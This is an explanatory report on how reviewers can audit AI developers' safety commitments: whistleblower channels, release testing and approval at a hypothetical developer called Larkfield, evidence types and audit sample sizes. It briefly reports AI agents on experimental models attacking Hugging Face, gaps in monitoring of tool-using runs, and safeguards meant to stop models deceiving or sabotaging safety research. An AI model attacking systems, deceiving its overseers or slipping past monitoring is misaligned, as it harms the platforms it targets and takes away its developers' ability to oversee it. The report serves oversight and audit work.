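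The reviewer can use the dates in each file to calculate how long the company took to acknowledge a report, decide what to do and close the case. Averages can hide the failures that matter. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020) reports that about 10% of companies did not respond in time. One answered a query about bribery three weeks late and blamed its mailbox. At an AI developer, a three-week delay could be harmless for a complaint about record-keeping, but it could leave a warning about next Monday's launch unanswered until after the launch.

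A quick reply can also be wrong. In the bribery query, a city council member who could later influence zoning decisions wanted to use the company's car park for a child's school. Of the 46 companies that gave a definite answer without asking for more information, about half approved the request and the rest refused it.

The reviewer checks who can see a report by examining the access permissions and the record of who opened each file, starting with the test report, whose readers should be easy to list. If an accused manager or the reporter's own manager can open the file, the promise of confidentiality is false. This check can't detect someone who passes on a name in conversation.

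The reviewer can test for retaliation most directly by comparing reporters' later pay, ratings, promotions and departures with those of similar colleagues, and checking whether the people who made those decisions knew about the report. This requires the reporters' names, so someone outside the management chain should match the records and replace the names with codes before the reviewer sees them. The reviewer usually can't track what happens to anonymous reporters.

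All five steps examine what happens to particular reports, which makes them process checks too.

### What a low number of reports means

Companies often count the reports they receive, but a low count isn't necessarily good news, because it depends on both how many problems staff see and how many of those they report. A company would receive eight reports if staff noticed 10 problems and reported 80% of them, or if they noticed 80 and reported 10%.

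Staff may stay silent because they are afraid, don't know the procedure, or think that nobody will act. The *2026 State of Ethics Hotlines Report* (2026) from Mitratech, which sells compliance software, advises managers not to assume that fewer reports are good or that more are bad.

The largest study of internal whistleblowing suggests that more reports can be a good sign. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 US public companies. They found that companies with more reports later faced fewer and smaller fines and lawsuits, the opposite of what we would expect if reports mainly reflected the amount of wrongdoing.

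*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives more detailed figures for an earlier version of the study. A one-standard-deviation increase in the use of a reporting system, a fairly large difference between companies, was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 8.9% less paid in settlements. Over three years, the figures were 6.9% and 20.4%. The study found no evidence that active internal systems were associated with more reports to regulators.

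The link between busier hotlines and fewer lawsuits is a correlation, and well-run companies may simply have both. The mix of reports also makes the finding less useful to an AI developer. Human-resources matters made up 54.9% of the reports, workplace safety 8.1% and accounting 0.7%. A few warnings about dangerous models would barely change totals like these, so a reviewer should count safety concerns separately.

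NAVEX's *Whistleblowers are a sign of healthy companies* adds that fast-growing companies tend to use their internal reporting systems less. NAVEX sells hotlines and supplied the data for the study, so it has an interest in the headline result, but the finding about growth is relevant to fast-growing AI developers.

The best way to interpret a low number of reports is to ask staff anonymously whether they saw a safety problem in the past year and whether they reported it. The answers give a rough estimate of the share of problems that go unreported, though staff who are afraid to report may also avoid the survey.

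### Policies and laws at AI developers

In July 2025 OpenAI was the only frontier developer that had published its whistleblowing policy, according to The AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers and campaigns for developers to publish their policies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a set of survey answers from November, Anthropic and xAI said they had policies but kept them private, and Z.ai declined to answer.

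Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported in late 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish its policy. In 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had updated its own policy after similar steps by Anthropic. The order of these events is clearer than their details.

The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) shows that a published policy is not necessarily a better one. OpenAI scored 10 for making its policy accessible but only 3 for the range of people it protected. Anthropic scored 0 for access but 10 for the range of people protected, which it had described in the Institute's survey. Their overall averages were nearly equal, at 4.8 for OpenAI and 4.7 for Anthropic. The scores are based on policy documents and companies' own descriptions of them.

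Transformer found OpenAI's policy, as it stood in 2025, general, with few specific guarantees. Transformer also noted that reports went through the legal team, which would have to defend the company if a complaint led to a dispute. A reviewer could identify this conflict of interest by reading the policy, but would need case files to know whether it had affected any investigation.

Several laws now require internal channels:

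| Law | Who must have a channel | What the channel must offer |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Listed companies | Confidential, anonymous reporting of accounting and auditing concerns |
| Whistleblower Directive (EU) | Generally, private employers with at least 50 workers | Acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Anonymous reporting of catastrophic dangers and breaches of the act, with monthly updates to the reporter |

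SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the closest to Larkfield's commitment A. It also bans contracts and policies that stop covered staff from making protected disclosures, as well as retaliation against those staff. At least every quarter, large developers must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. These duties should leave dated records that a reviewer can check, such as a series of updates to the reporter if a safety report stayed open for five months.

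The law protects fewer people than commitment A does. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might not protect an engineer on another team who noticed a danger. Transformer notes that SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a wider definition of employees and a lower threshold for protected information.

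SB 53 addresses one complaint that AI staff had made about older laws. In a 2024 open letter quoted in CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*, thirteen current and former staff of frontier developers argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger even if the company has broken no law.

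Outsiders can confirm a published policy's wording and talk to former staff. If a company publishes the contact details for its whistleblower line, they could also test the line as Soltes did. They can't trace closed cases or compare reporters' pay unless the company lets them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Companies* asks developers to publish some of the missing evidence, including retaliation complaints, reporters' satisfaction and the share who later left. These figures would help, but the company would still choose and count the cases, so someone would need to check the figures against the case files.

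### Agreements and silence

A company can have a good whistleblower channel and still discourage people from using it. OpenAI once required departing staff to sign agreements not to disparage the company if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned. The Information reports that OpenAI has since removed the policy. In July 2024, insiders also complained that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements seemed to require them to get permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar such disclosures, according to Transformer.

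A company may stop using a clause without releasing the people already bound by it, so a reviewer should read the agreements people signed, including old ones, as well as the current template. Former staff are worth interviewing for the same reason, though the company may first have to confirm in writing that they are free to talk.

Current staff may not report concerns even when no contract stops them. Homewood and colleagues list several reasons, including fear of retaliation, the belief that nothing will change and the wish to protect their pay. They also cite evidence that groups can become less honest when everyone shares the reward. This is a particular problem at an AI developer whose staff own shares and expect a launch to raise the shares' value.

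AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and found that many did not know or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said managers automatically learned which staff had taken training on how to report. AIWI campaigns on this issue, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to respond, so its evidence can't show how common these problems are. But it does suggest specific checks for a reviewer, such as finding out who is told which staff took the training.

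Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, anonymous surveys and a clear statement of what confidentiality agreements allow. The reviewer should also choose whom to interview, since managers could otherwise select only contented staff. These measures don't guarantee candour, but they can help. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers.

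### Testing commitment A at Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield has 900 staff and the review covers two years. The reviewer begins with the policy, which was in force throughout and covers employees and contractors. But 11 former employees are bound by an old non-disparagement clause with no exception for safety concerns. Commitment A is in place for current staff, though they may wonder what they will have to sign when they leave.

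Next, the reviewer submits test reports by web form, phone and email. Larkfield answers the web form and phone reports within two days, but the email bounces. The log contains 24 safety reports, few enough for the reviewer to trace them all. The file is complete in 21 cases. The other three reports, all anonymous, have no recorded reason for closure. The access records show that for several months, reports sat in a shared folder that some line managers could open.

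Fourteen of the reporters gave their names, and four of them left the company within a year. Similar colleagues left at a rate of 12% a year, so the reviewer would have expected one or two departures. If reporting made no difference, four or more would still leave about 8% of the time. The four departures are a reason to look harder, but they don't establish retaliation.

The individual files are more informative. Two of the four took better-paid jobs elsewhere and tell the reviewer that their reports had nothing to do with their leaving. Larkfield had put the third on a redundancy list before the report. The fourth had three years of good ratings. Six weeks after this person reported a concern, a manager who had opened the report in the shared folder gave them a poor rating. Larkfield can't produce any record of poor work to explain the change.

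That case is strong evidence that Larkfield broke commitment A at least once. The reviewer should also look at ratings, project assignments and access to computing power for the ten named reporters who stayed, because a company can punish people without dismissing them. For the ten anonymous reports, the reviewer can judge only how Larkfield handled each concern.

If the log had been empty, the reviewer would have had no cases to trace or reporters to follow. The reviewer could still have confirmed that two of the three routes worked, but not that people who used them were safe.

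An anonymous survey helps show whether staff speak up at all. Of 600 who reply, 60 say they saw a safety problem in the past year, and 15 of those say they reported it. The other 45 most often say they stayed silent because they expected trouble with their manager. Strictly, this finding belongs in an adequacy review, since Larkfield promised only that staff could report safely. But the reviewer should still tell the board, because the channel will miss most of what witnesses know if most of them are afraid to use it.

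## Turning an AI safety commitment into process checks

A reviewer can trace a whistleblower's report from one person to the next, but Larkfield's commitment B, to test and approve frontier models before release or wide internal use, is only a sentence in a safety framework. Before the reviewer checks any records, somebody has to decide what would count as keeping the commitment. Somebody also has to decide what the reviewer may see, because a release log reveals far more than an organisation chart.

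### Three ways to assess a commitment

Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to turn a safety commitment into process checks. The easiest is to grade the commitment as written. If a company has promised to seek internal and external feedback on its reports about a model's capabilities, the reviewer marks that promise as kept, partly kept or broken. Readers can match each grade to a sentence in the framework. But two reviewers may interpret the same sentence differently, and the company learns little from a poor grade about what to fix.

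Alternatively, the company can translate the commitment into controls. It first lists objectives, the outcomes that must hold if it is keeping the commitment. Then the company, or a firm it hires, identifies the controls that already serve each objective and designs any that are missing. Staff put all the controls into practice before the review begins. The reviewer tests a random set of controls for each objective and records any deviations and doubts.

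For the safety-case objective in the mock example from Homewood and colleagues, the reviewer answers yes or no for each of five controls:

- Two team members are the designated safety-case monitors.
- The on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents.
- Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback.
- Staff review the threat model every quarter.
- Staff hold a check-in meeting about the safety case after each release.

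Staff should find controls like these easier to follow than a vague promise, and the reviewer can tell the company exactly which one failed. The company can also borrow from existing standards. But the list takes a lot of work to write, may need rewriting before the next review, and could slow the company's response to new risks.

The third way is to translate the commitment into processes and grade how mature each one is. Homewood and colleagues illustrate this with a commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous capability thresholds:

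| Level | What forecasting looks like |
|---|---|
| 1. Reactive | The company does little or no forecasting |
| 2. Repeatable | Staff follow a described process on a regular cycle, and managers make some use of the results |
| 3. Defined and managed | Staff follow a full process consistently, consider unexpected capabilities, and managers use the forecasts in all preparedness decisions |
| 4. Sustained | Staff track the accuracy of forecasts, seek outside feedback and update forecasts when new information arrives |
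| 5. Optimised | Forecasts consistently match the best human forecasters, and a reviewer can reproduce the accuracy scores |

The company sets a target level for each process, often level 3, and complies if it reaches that level. This method can handle complicated processes and encourages the company to keep improving them, but it is costly and can draw attention away from problems that need a single fix. Homewood and colleagues think it probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs, because the company has to define several levels when only one of them marks compliance.

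The reviewer needs controls rather than maturity grades for commitment B, because Larkfield could have a well-managed release process at level 3 and still break its promise by releasing one untested model. A grade makes more sense for forecasting, where no single event would be a comparable failure.

### Four kinds of information

The choice of method also depends on what the company will let the reviewer see. Homewood and colleagues sort the possible sources into four kinds:

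| Kind | Examples | What it could reveal about commitment B |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, public statements, interviews with executives | Who is responsible for approving a release |
| Procedural | Process documents, internal reports, approval emails, request tickets | Which steps staff should take, and when somebody signed the approval |
| Operational | Staff interviews, message threads, meetings, walkthroughs | Whether staff take those steps or work around them |
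| Technical | Test results, system logs, monitoring tools, access to models | Which version staff tested, and when people began using it |

A reviewer with only structural information about Larkfield would see a framework that promises testing, an organization chart that lists a head of safety, and board minutes that record a successful launch. These documents would look the same if staff had tested the wrong version of the model, if a result had arrived late, if the head of safety had signed without reading the report, or if hundreds of staff had used the model before the tests. Homewood and colleagues add that structural sources give no insight into safety culture, and that a control framework may be inappropriate when they are the only sources used, since checking controls usually requires more detailed information.

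In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The next month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. An accurate organisation chart showing a monitoring team would not have revealed this gap, but a reviewer could have found it by comparing a list of all such runs with a list of the monitored ones. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges a wider gap between OpenAI's public assurances of oversight and its practice.

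More access increases the risk of leaks. Homewood and colleagues rate walkthroughs, system logs and test results as highly confidential. But they rate process documents and internal reports as less confidential than board minutes, so a company worried about leaks could still share its release checklist. Some access now goes much further. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give outside assessors access to saved versions of models, source code and monitoring systems, and let them talk with its researchers.

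### Wording that a reviewer can test

Some promises in current frameworks can be used as process checks almost as written. Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to "publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months", setting out the risks of its models and its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy them. A reviewer could check this against the publication dates. Anthropic also promises to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, which the reviewer could check against a distribution list.

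Another promise in the same policy is too vague to test as written. Anthropic promises to publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The reviewer would need to know which capabilities count, how large a gain is significant, who decides, and where that person records the decision. Without those details, a missing analysis could mean that Anthropic broke its promise or that it judged the new model not to be significantly more capable.

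A precise deadline can hide the same problem. Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis of an internal model after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Staff could take four months to make that determination and the company would still meet the deadline. A reviewer should therefore also ask what event requires staff to start assessing a model, and check when it occurred.

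Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a commitment similar to commitment B: "We conduct a critical capability assessment prior to the first external deployment" of a new frontier model. A reviewer can check most of this by comparing the assessment and deployment dates. But the company may skip the assessment for a low-risk deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, if "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. The reviewer would need to know which committee that is and see a list of the deployments it has exempted. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the governance section is thin and that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

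OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy a model that reaches the High capability threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A reviewer can check whether mitigation came before deployment, but not whether the risks were low enough, unless OpenAI explains what evidence it would accept and who has to be satisfied by it.

OpenAI ran into trouble over the wording of its safety commitment in February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says this was the first launch OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog, the Midas Project, believed this classification should have triggered special safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety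 research. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misinterpreted the framework. It also called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model. Better records wouldn't have settled this dispute, because both sides could have agreed about what OpenAI did and still disagreed about what it had promised. Since the clarification came out with the launch, nobody outside OpenAI could have relied on it before then. A reviewer should get clarifications like this in writing before looking at any results.

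The reviewer also has to establish which document contains the promise. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. Some documents contain both promises and aims. Anthropic calls the goals in its safety roadmap public goals, not "hard commitments", and says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy was stricter and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. It would be a basic mistake for a reviewer to fail a company for missing an aim, or for breaking a promise it had since withdrawn.

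*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most developers used discretionary phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important actions, including pausing development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves to customers. This rule is testable and, like commitment B, covers internal use. But OpenAI says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders, so a reviewer who found no sign that the group had looked at a launch would not have found a violation.

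Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing such clauses with if-then commitments, for example by naming the conditions under which a company must consult outside experts. Until companies do that, a reviewer can ask for internal documents that define the terms more precisely, then publish those definitions with the findings. If there are none, the reviewer should report that they could not determine compliance.

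### Commitment B, failure by failure

Larkfield's reviewer first asks for definitions, which Larkfield gives in writing. A frontier model is any model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power. "Wide use" means access for more than 50 staff. The required tests are those in a plan that testers fix before they start, and only the head of safety can approve the results. Because engineers often adjust a model during testing, a result may carry over to a later version if a short comparison test shows a gain of less than three percentage points.

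These definitions matter as much as the checks that follow. If Larkfield had set the limit for wide use at 500 staff, its promise would have been much easier to keep, so the reviewer should report the limit it chose.

The objective is now specific. Before a frontier model reaches any customer or more than 50 staff, testers must have a valid result for every planned test, and the head of safety must have read and approved the report. The reviewer lists the ways this could fail and looks for a control and a record to match each one:

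| What could go wrong | Control | Record | Precise enough alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers used an earlier version of the model | The release system compares the model file with the file that testers used | File fingerprints in the test results and the release log | Yes, for customer launches |
| A result arrives after the launch | The release system blocks a launch while any planned test lacks a result | Test plan, times of results, time of launch | Yes, for customer launches |
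| The head of safety signs without reading the report | The head of safety must send written questions and receive answers before signing | Document access log, questions and answers, interviews | No |
| Staff use the model widely before the tests are finished | A rule limits access to 50 people until approval | Access logs of internal servers | No, because staff apply it by hand |
| Nobody registers the model as a frontier model | Finance staff compare computing bills with the model register every month | Bills, register, notes on differences | No, because it may work too late |

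A file fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the code, so matching fingerprints are strong evidence that testers and customers had the same model.

For customer launches, the release system alone can support the conclusion about versions and timing. The reviewer has to confirm that every customer launch goes through it, that test results reach it without anyone retyping them, that few people can override it, and that each override or rule change leaves a record. If so, the reviewer can skip the testers' own checklist and the project manager's launch meeting, which guard against the same failures less reliably.

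Logs are not enough to verify the head of safety's approval. They can show that someone opened a report, but not that the person understood it or felt free to refuse approval. The reviewer has to read the questions and answers, and interview the head of safety and the testers privately.

The monthly comparison of bills and models can't prevent a breach, since staff might use an unregistered model for weeks before anyone noticed. It still needs testing because the other checks depend on it. If a model never entered the register, the release system might not require tests for it, and a reviewer working from the register would never know the model existed.

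### Following one release

For the walkthrough, the reviewer, not Larkfield, chooses the release, and picks a model called Heron.

| Date | What happened | Where the reviewer found it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Training ended, and staff registered Heron as a frontier model | Model register |
| 4 March | Testers began work on version 1 | Testing system |
| 9 March | 240 staff gained access through an internal coding assistant | Access log of the research servers |
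| 13 March | Engineers trained Heron further and created version 2 | Training log |
| 17 March | Testers finished the cyber and autonomy tests on version 2, but kept the biology result from version 1 | Testing system |
| 18 March | The head of safety approved the report | Approval record |
| 19 March | The release system blocked version 2, and the release manager overrode the block | Release log |
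| 20 March | Customers gained access to version 2 | Release log |

The override followed Larkfield's written rule. The system had blocked the launch because the biology result belonged to version 1, but testers had also run the short comparison test on both versions. The score had risen from 41% to 42%, within the three-point limit, and the release manager had attached that result to the override, as the rule required. Without a written rule, the reviewer could not have told whether the override was legitimate.

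Under this rule, the model could gain ten points without a new biology test if engineers made five small changes in a row and each raised the score by two points. Larkfield can prevent this by always comparing a new version with the last one that went through the full test. Google DeepMind's staff do the same under its framework, using the last version that had a full capability assessment.

The checks found no problems with the approval. The head of safety opened the 58-page report on 17 March, sent the testers two questions about the cyber results, and signed only after they replied. In private interviews, neither the head of safety nor the testers described any pressure to finish early.

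The internal coding assistant runs on research servers that the release system doesn't control, and it gave 240 people access to Heron from 9 March, nine days before the approval. Nobody had tried to hide this. The engineers considered it part of testing and didn't know that the limit of 50 applied to them. For Heron, Larkfield kept its promise about customers but broke the one about internal use. A reviewer who checked only the release log would have missed the breach.

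To check that the block works, the reviewer asks an engineer to submit a harmless dummy model without a test report and watches whether the release system rejects it. This is like sending a test message to a whistleblower hotline.

The research servers have no automatic block to test, but the reviewer can still compare the day each model's fifty-first user gained access with the day the model was approved. Commitment B is a promise about the order of these events, so if the dates are reliable and the list of models is complete, they show whether Larkfield kept the promise during the period. Heron's dates alone can't show this, and how many other releases to trace depends on how much evidence the reviewer needs. As in financial audit, a clean record doesn't prove that a control works, since the good dates might be due more to luck or careful staff, and it is only weak evidence about next year.

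### Controls that a company writes for itself

Under this method, the company or a firm it pays usually writes the controls, so it could choose ones that are easy to pass. Controls might also be too easy without any bad intent. In the mock example about safety cases, a company could pass all five controls with a badly outdated safety case, because none of them requires anyone to update it after learning something new. Homewood and colleagues meant the list only as an illustration, but real lists could have the same fault.

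Larkfield's reviewer guarded against this by listing the possible failures before accepting any controls. Any failure without a matching control then shows up as an empty row in the table. The reviewer should also test each control's design, and publish the list of controls and the test results where security allows.

Grading the original sentence doesn't avoid box-ticking either. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews may turn into box-ticking when commitments are vague enough to cover a wide range of behaviour, and controls help to solve that problem. The objection is a good reason not to accept the company's list as it stands, but it doesn't justify doing without a list. A reviewer who wants to be hired again may still not look very hard for empty rows.

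### Controls that fall behind the technology

AI developers change their models and safeguards quickly, so a fixed list of controls may soon be out of date. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. In August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was developing, might have critical cyber capabilities, and began requiring monitoring whenever the model ran with tools. It also planned to revise its Preparedness Framework. A reviewer using a list from January would have missed the monitoring requirement and might have spent time on controls that no longer mattered.

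The remedy is to keep the objective stable and let the controls change, recording the date and reason for each change. Larkfield can replace its biology tests every few months without altering commitment B. The reviewer then checks each release against the controls in force on its release date, and checks separately whether the changes left any failure without a control.

Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with the safeguards it describes in its Risk Reports or to track and report noteworthy changes and deviations. This flexibility lets staff respond to new threats without waiting for a new policy. But it also means Anthropic could weaken a safeguard and still comply by reporting the change, although it says it should make a strong attempt to avoid lasting changes that significantly raise the risk. A reviewer of such a promise should list the changes prominently, because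 readers would learn very little from a finding of compliance alone.

The speed of the technology doesn't fully excuse vague promises, since OpenAI wrote a specific control within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. Under the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A reviewer could test this by comparing the time of each alert with the time when staff dismissed it or paused the work.

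### Judgements with no procedure behind them

Some commitments depend on a judgement that no one can confirm from a log. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and under its framework the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Turning that decision into a yes-or-no control could make things worse if staff began aiming for a convenient number instead of thinking about the risk.

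A reviewer can still examine how people reached the judgement if they had to write down their argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for desired behaviour. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI treats that as a long-term aim because it is hard to be as rigorous about AI as about aviation or nuclear power.

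Anthropic already describes a process for its Risk Reports. Its experts draft a report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. They then share the report and the internal feedback with the board and with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. A reviewer could check whether the report's argument existed before the decision, whether it covered the threats the company had promised to consider, whether the people deciding had seen the strongest objections, and whether anyone had answered them.

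None of this shows that the judgement was right. A company can thoroughly document a bad decision, and only an adequacy review by people who understand the risks is likely to expose it. Larkfield would still have kept commitment B if its head of safety had read a worrying biology result, asked good questions, and approved a model that most experts would have held back.

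## How much evidence each level needs

Larkfield's reviewer followed a single release, Heron, from training to launch and learned little from it about the others. How much more evidence to collect depends on what kind is available, how often the control operates and how much harm a missed failure could do. High-level controls are harder to assess because many leave few records.

### Kinds of evidence

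In paragraph .50 of AS 2201, the PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most:

| Test | Example at Larkfield | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asking the head of safety how approvals work | The answer may be mistaken or rehearsed |
| Observation | Sitting in on an approval meeting | Staff may behave differently on other days |
| Inspection | Reading the approval record and the test report | A record may not show how carefully someone did the work |
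| Re-performance | Running a comparison test again | It covers only the cases the reviewer repeats |

Under AS 2201, inquiry alone can't support a conclusion that a control works. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which US government auditors use, explains the limits of other kinds of evidence. Observation is highly reliable evidence of what happened while the auditor was watching, but not of what happened at any other time. Initials on a document show only that somebody initialled it, so the auditor should also ask that person what they did before initialling. A procedures manual may be evidence of a control's design, but it isn't evidence that anyone uses the control.

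A sign-off proves little by itself, so Larkfield's reviewer gave more weight to the head of safety's questions about Heron than to the signature.

This ranking is hard to apply to high-level controls. According to paragraph .51, documentary evidence may not exist for some of them, such as management's philosophy and operating style. Reviewers can't reperform such controls either, which leaves mostly inquiry and observation. GAO says the right amount of either is a matter of judgement that auditors can't readily quantify.

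GAO says that specific answers are usually more reliable than general ones, written answers are more reliable than spoken ones, and answers from several people are more reliable than an answer from one. The reviewer could ask several people separately when someone at Larkfield last delayed a launch over a safety concern and what happened to that person, instead of asking whether Larkfield's leaders value safety. If they name the same launch, the reviewer can answer part of the question about attitudes by inspecting its records.

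The PCAOB also notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control isn't working than to conclude that it is. One access log was enough to establish that Larkfield broke its promise about Heron's internal use, but confirming that it kept the promise for every model would require more than one log.

### How many items to test

Some process-level controls, such as a second engineer's approval of each change to a monitoring system, operate hundreds of times a year, so they leave enough records to sample. The reviewer first sets a tolerable deviation rate, the highest failure rate that would still be acceptable.

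Suppose that rate is 5%. If the control really failed 5% of the time, each randomly chosen record would have a 95% chance of being clean, and the chance that n records were all clean would be 0.95 to the power n. The reviewer makes n large enough to push that chance below an acceptable risk, such as 5%, which auditors call 95% confidence. If the reviewer expects to find no deviations, the sample size is:

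n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − tolerable deviation rate), rounded up

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At 95% confidence, a tolerable rate of 10% needs 29 items and a rate of 5% needs 59.

Audit guidance gives nearly the same numbers. In *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) surveyed six large accounting firms and found that the firms' typical choices implied samples of 22 to 59 items.

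| Confidence | Tolerable rate | Formula | Published sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 32 | 32 (GAO) |
| 90% | 10% | 22 | 22 (Christensen and colleagues) |
| 90% | 5% | 45 | 45 (GAO) |
| 95% | 5% | 59 | 59 (Christensen and colleagues), 58 (GAO) |

GAO's sample of 58 gives 94.9% confidence, so the difference hardly matters. The choice of inputs matters much more. The inspector general of the US housing department lets its auditors choose 90%, 95% or 99% confidence (HUD OIG, 2011). At 99% confidence and a tolerable rate of 5%, the formula gives a sample of 90 items.

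GAO ordinarily uses a 90% confidence level when testing controls because its auditors also get evidence about controls from other work, including direct checks of the figures in the accounts. A reviewer of an AI developer may have less of this other evidence and so need a larger sample.

GAO also adjusts its sample size when it tests whether an agency's transactions complied with the law. It may test 32 transactions if it has judged the agency's compliance controls effective, and 58 if it hasn't. Effective controls reduce the sample by almost half, but the auditors still test transactions.

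The formula works only if the reviewer chooses at random from a complete list. If staff can leave awkward cases off the list, a larger sample won't help. The reviewer also has to decide how to treat missing records. GAO tells auditors to count an item as a deviation if they can't test it in any suitable way. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that AI auditors draw adverse conclusions if a company refuses access without adequate justification.

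Testing more items after finding a deviation makes a bad control more likely to pass. Two of the firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed said they could double the sample and accept the control if they found no more deviations. A control that fails 5% of the time has about a 10% chance of producing 45 clean records. If the reviewer responds to a single deviation by testing another 45 items, the control's overall chance of passing rises to about 12%. GAO tells auditors to consult a sampling specialist before extending a sample. Auditors who expect an occasional deviation can start with 78 items and accept one deviation.

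### Rare events

Sampling works badly when a control operates only a few times. Suppose Larkfield made 12 releases during the review period, 2 of them skipped the release gate, and the reviewer samples 4. Of the 495 ways to choose 4 releases from 12, 210 include neither of the 2 that skipped the gate, so the reviewer would miss both about 42% of the time.

The reviewer would have to check 9 of the 12 releases to reduce that chance below 5%. If only one release had skipped the gate, checking 11 would still leave a one-in-twelve chance of missing it, so the reviewer should check all 12.

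Checking all 12 releases is stricter than normal audit practice. For a monthly control, GAO suggests testing two to four instances and relying on other evidence for the rest. But GAO also says auditors may need to test every instance of a control that operates only once or twice a year. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, from the FRC, the UK's audit regulator, describes sampling as a technique for when testing everything would be impractical, and checking 12 releases is practical.

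A single untested release breaks commitment B, so the commitment's tolerable deviation rate is zero. The formula would then divide by zero, and only checking every release is enough.

The same problem affects promises about very large numbers of events. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces figures from the US accounting profession's sampling guide, shows that when a sample of 300 items contains no deviations, the true deviation rate could still be as high as 1.0%. If 10 of an AI developer's 100,000 model runs went unmonitored, a random sample of 300 would miss all 10 about 97% of the time. Only comparing the complete lists, a check that could have exposed OpenAI's monitoring gap, would reliably find them.

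Automated controls need fewer tests of the control itself, because software normally treats identical cases the same way until someone changes it. Larkfield's reviewer has already seen the release system reject a dummy model, and now needs evidence that nobody changed or bypassed the block during the rest of the period. That depends on the controls over software changes, which may be part of company-wide IT policy. GAO warns that weak general controls of this kind can make the controls that depend on them ineffective, so the evidence for this process-level control includes evidence about a high-level one.

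If a reporting channel has received no reports, the reviewer has nothing to sample and has to rely on test reports, a form of re-performance. Test reports can't show how Larkfield treats real reporters, so the reviewer should describe that part of commitment A as untested.

### What each test adds

An invented example shows how much a reviewer could learn from a policy review and a process test. In it, 10,000 companies have promised to test their models before release, and 70% keep the promise. A policy review checks that the framework is clear and the board has approved it. Of the compliant companies, 95% pass, but so do 80% of the non-compliant ones, since it is easy to write a good policy and ignore it. A process test compares release records with test results, and 90% of compliant companies and 15% of non-compliant ones pass it.

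| Tests passed | Compliant companies | Non-compliant companies | Chance that a company in this group complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 7,000 | 3,000 | 70% |
| Policy review | 6,650 | 2,400 | 73% |
| Process test | 6,300 | 450 | 93% |
| Both | 5,985 | 360 | 94% |

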